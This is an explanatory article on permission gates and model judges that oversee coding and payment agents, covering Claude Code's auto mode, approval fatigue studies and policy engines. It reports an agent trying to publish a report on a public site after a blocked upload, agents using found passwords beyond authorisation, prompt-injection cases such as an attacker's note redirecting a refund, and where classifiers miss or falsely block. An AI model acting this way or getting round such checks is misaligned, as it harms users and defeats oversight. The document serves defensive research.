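Explaining to the agent why an action was blocked is the least burdensome option. It requires no human attention, and the gate's decisions remain as predictable as before because the rules stay the same. For example, when FORGE blocks an email because untrusted material has influenced the agent, it returns a message with a description of the problem and an instruction not to email external addresses. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the agent can then stop or change course instead of retrying.

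Explaining refusals seems to have a modest effect on finished tasks. When Sankar and colleagues replaced bare refusals with explained ones, the completion rate rose by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points for four of their five models and fell by 4.7 points for the largest. The explanations probably didn't cause that drop. Of the 43 tasks the largest model completed with bare refusals but failed with explained ones, 35 failed without the gate refusing anything, so the model had no explanation to read.

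Sankar and colleagues also tested whether software could correct a refused call without the model's help, by searching for a similar call that served the same purpose and that the policy allowed. Of 1,613 refusals, only 252 came from the values in the call, such as the destination of a refund. In the rest, the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or shouldn't have made the call at all. The software found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252, or about 5% of all refusals, typically in about two milliseconds. Of these alternatives, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method. The test doesn't show how many tasks the corrections would have saved, because the agents never received them.

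Telling an agent why an action was blocked doesn't help if the task has no permitted route. An agent that needs to open Bob's link still can't open it after learning that the user never typed the address. The agent may also come up with a route that is worse than the original. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

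### Asking a person

A person can supply facts that the gate lacks. The payment assistant's owner knows whether the electrician came on Sunday and what price they agreed on, so asking the owner could in principle correct every false block. But the agent has to wait for the answer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer who started a coding agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. If it had stopped at 10:05 to ask about a harmless command, he would have found almost nothing in the morning.

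Frequent permission prompts also tire the person who answers them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, though a careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

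*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Many said agents reduced their workload but were mentally demanding to supervise.

Some approval prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

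### The planted command

To find out how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands (937).

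The classifier let 116 commands through, and people stopped six of them. Asking a person about every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study instead of their own codebases. They had less to lose than a developer at work and knew less about which files mattered, so the result may understate how often developers catch such commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, so the study measures protection but not lost work.

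People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the later figure may also overrepresent testers who click without reading, since they would get through more prompts.

People can do much better than this under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Yan's figures imply that the first group stopped about 60% of the overreach, compared with 54% for the model and 40% for the group with standing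 rules. People stay alert more easily when seven requests in 18 are bad than when one in 50 is, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. The two studies also used different people and tasks.

The standing rules did worst because participants, who could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them after the participant had approved them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but writing them took time, so the total time spent was not reliably lower.

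Both studies support asking for approval rarely, and for actions that people recognise as important. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. One requires his approval for any message to another person, and another checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with a mixture of fixed rules and a model judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for an action:

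- Tools that only read, such as file search, run without review. So do actions that the user has permitted with a narrow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

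The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't receive the agent's prose, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

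| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real calls came from Anthropic's employees. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

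The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The reduction in false blocks matters a great deal for long tasks. If false blocks were independent, cutting their rate from 8.5% to 0.4% of calls would reduce the share of 50-call tasks with at least one from 99% to 18%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has the same difficulty as a rule about "genuine" bills, because the user's words don't determine the answer.

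When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the process. An isolated false block therefore adds one retry, but if the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action, an unattended task can end after three attempts.

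Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What outside tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April, was the first independent test of auto mode. It used 128 prompts that requested tasks such as cancelling a job or cleaning up old branches, but deliberately left unclear which items the user meant or how much damage a mistake would do. Auto mode let through most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Many of these were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

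It also blocked 22 of 111 authorised actions, a false-block rate of 19.8%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper. Among only the actions that reached the classifier, the rate is 31.9%.

Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. A judge can be right about nearly all routine calls and still often be wrong when a request is ambiguous. An owner who sends a judge only the unclear cases should therefore expect a false-block rate closer to 20% than to 0.4%.

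Some cases are unclear only because the judge lacks information. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but asks for more independent evidence about the classifier. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a particular tool before running the tests. The command looks ordinary, but the tool steals data. He would prefer to run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

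In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on pairs of tasks. The user's request and the command were identical within each pair, but in one task the command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. When the judge read only the conversation, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gave the same judge a short report of its effects. With the report, the judge wrongly blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions and correctly blocked 84.3% of the dangerous ones. Almost all of the false blocks came from missing evidence, so making the judge stricter or more lenient wouldn't have fixed them.

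The judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report, and the isolated run added half a second to each command it allowed. The method works for changes to files, which software can undo, but not for bank transfers.

Wu, Chen and colleagues also ran auto mode on 682 tasks designed so that carrying out the request naively would cause harm. Their agent safely completed 44.0% of them, compared with 57.4% for the same agent without an approval step. This 13-point gap is a poor estimate of how much auto mode reduces safe task completion for Claude's users, because the agent and the classifier both used other companies' models and the agent without approval ran in a different program. Auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions of the paired tasks.

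### A gate and a verifier on the same tasks

Yu and colleagues compared their compiled gate with a model verifier that reads the dialogue, which they had rebuilt from a rival design. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded in 47.6% of runs with the gate and 47.2% with the verifier. It succeeded in all five runs on 32% of tasks with the gate and 38% with the verifier. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a test with only 50 tasks could have missed a moderate difference.

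The verifier and the gate differed more clearly in running time and model calls. An average simulation took 74% longer with the verifier (37.1 seconds) than with the gate (21.3 seconds). The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 simulations, while the gate needed none and took microseconds to decide.

The verifier's results also depended on the model behind it. When Yu and colleagues switched to a model they could run locally, the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs fell to 16%, half the gate's figure. A company whose verifier runs on a provider's model could see a similar change after the provider updates that model, even if nobody has edited the policy.

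We can learn little from this comparison about recovering lost work, because the gate lost no work on the airline tasks. A verifier would have far more to recover on the Slack tasks, where it could read Bob's message and see that the user had asked for the article.

### Rules in plain English

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, take the opposite approach to NOMOS. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a model interprets them each time the agent proposes a tool call. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the engine doesn't translate the rules into a policy language. The model also checks whether the call fits what the user asked for. A call must pass both checks, and a refusal includes a reason the agent can relay to the user.

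Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, gives the example of a finance team whose rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Code could check the addresses, but it couldn't reliably tell whether an email contained unreleased results. A fixed rule would have to block every outside email or rely on someone having labelled the confidential ones. The best argument for a judge is that it can let harmless emails through without anyone having to define "results" in code.

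Other rules in Google's documentation don't need a judge. One allows refund requests only for $80 or less, and code can check that limit exactly. A Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them.

Google presents these policies as an addition to fixed access controls, so the judge can only tighten those controls and can't recover work they block. Auto mode's classifier has more power, since its approval is enough to run a command that no fixed rule permits.

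The best argument for keeping models out of enforcement is that an attacker's text can't change the result of comparing two account numbers. That is why Yu and colleagues' gate could block every payment to the attacker's account. A model judge that reads the conversation may also read the attacker's text. Predictability matters too, and is why Microsoft bars language models from its engine's decisions.

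Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the two approaches in *MetaPermit*. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but the transaction history contains a note from an attacker, Eve, telling the agent to send the money to her instead. When the agent proposes paying Eve, a model answers five set questions about the payment, such as whether Alice's request justifies the recipient. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Here the model finds that the recipient isn't justified, so the rules block the payment and return the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob.

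Two of the five questions concern only Alice's request, so Eve's note can't influence those answers. Ma and colleagues report that their system's decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that allowed or refused calls directly, and that no malicious call ran in their tests. An auditor can see which answer led to a refusal. But if the model answers that Alice's request justifies paying Eve, and no other answer triggers a refusal, the fixed rules will allow the payment.
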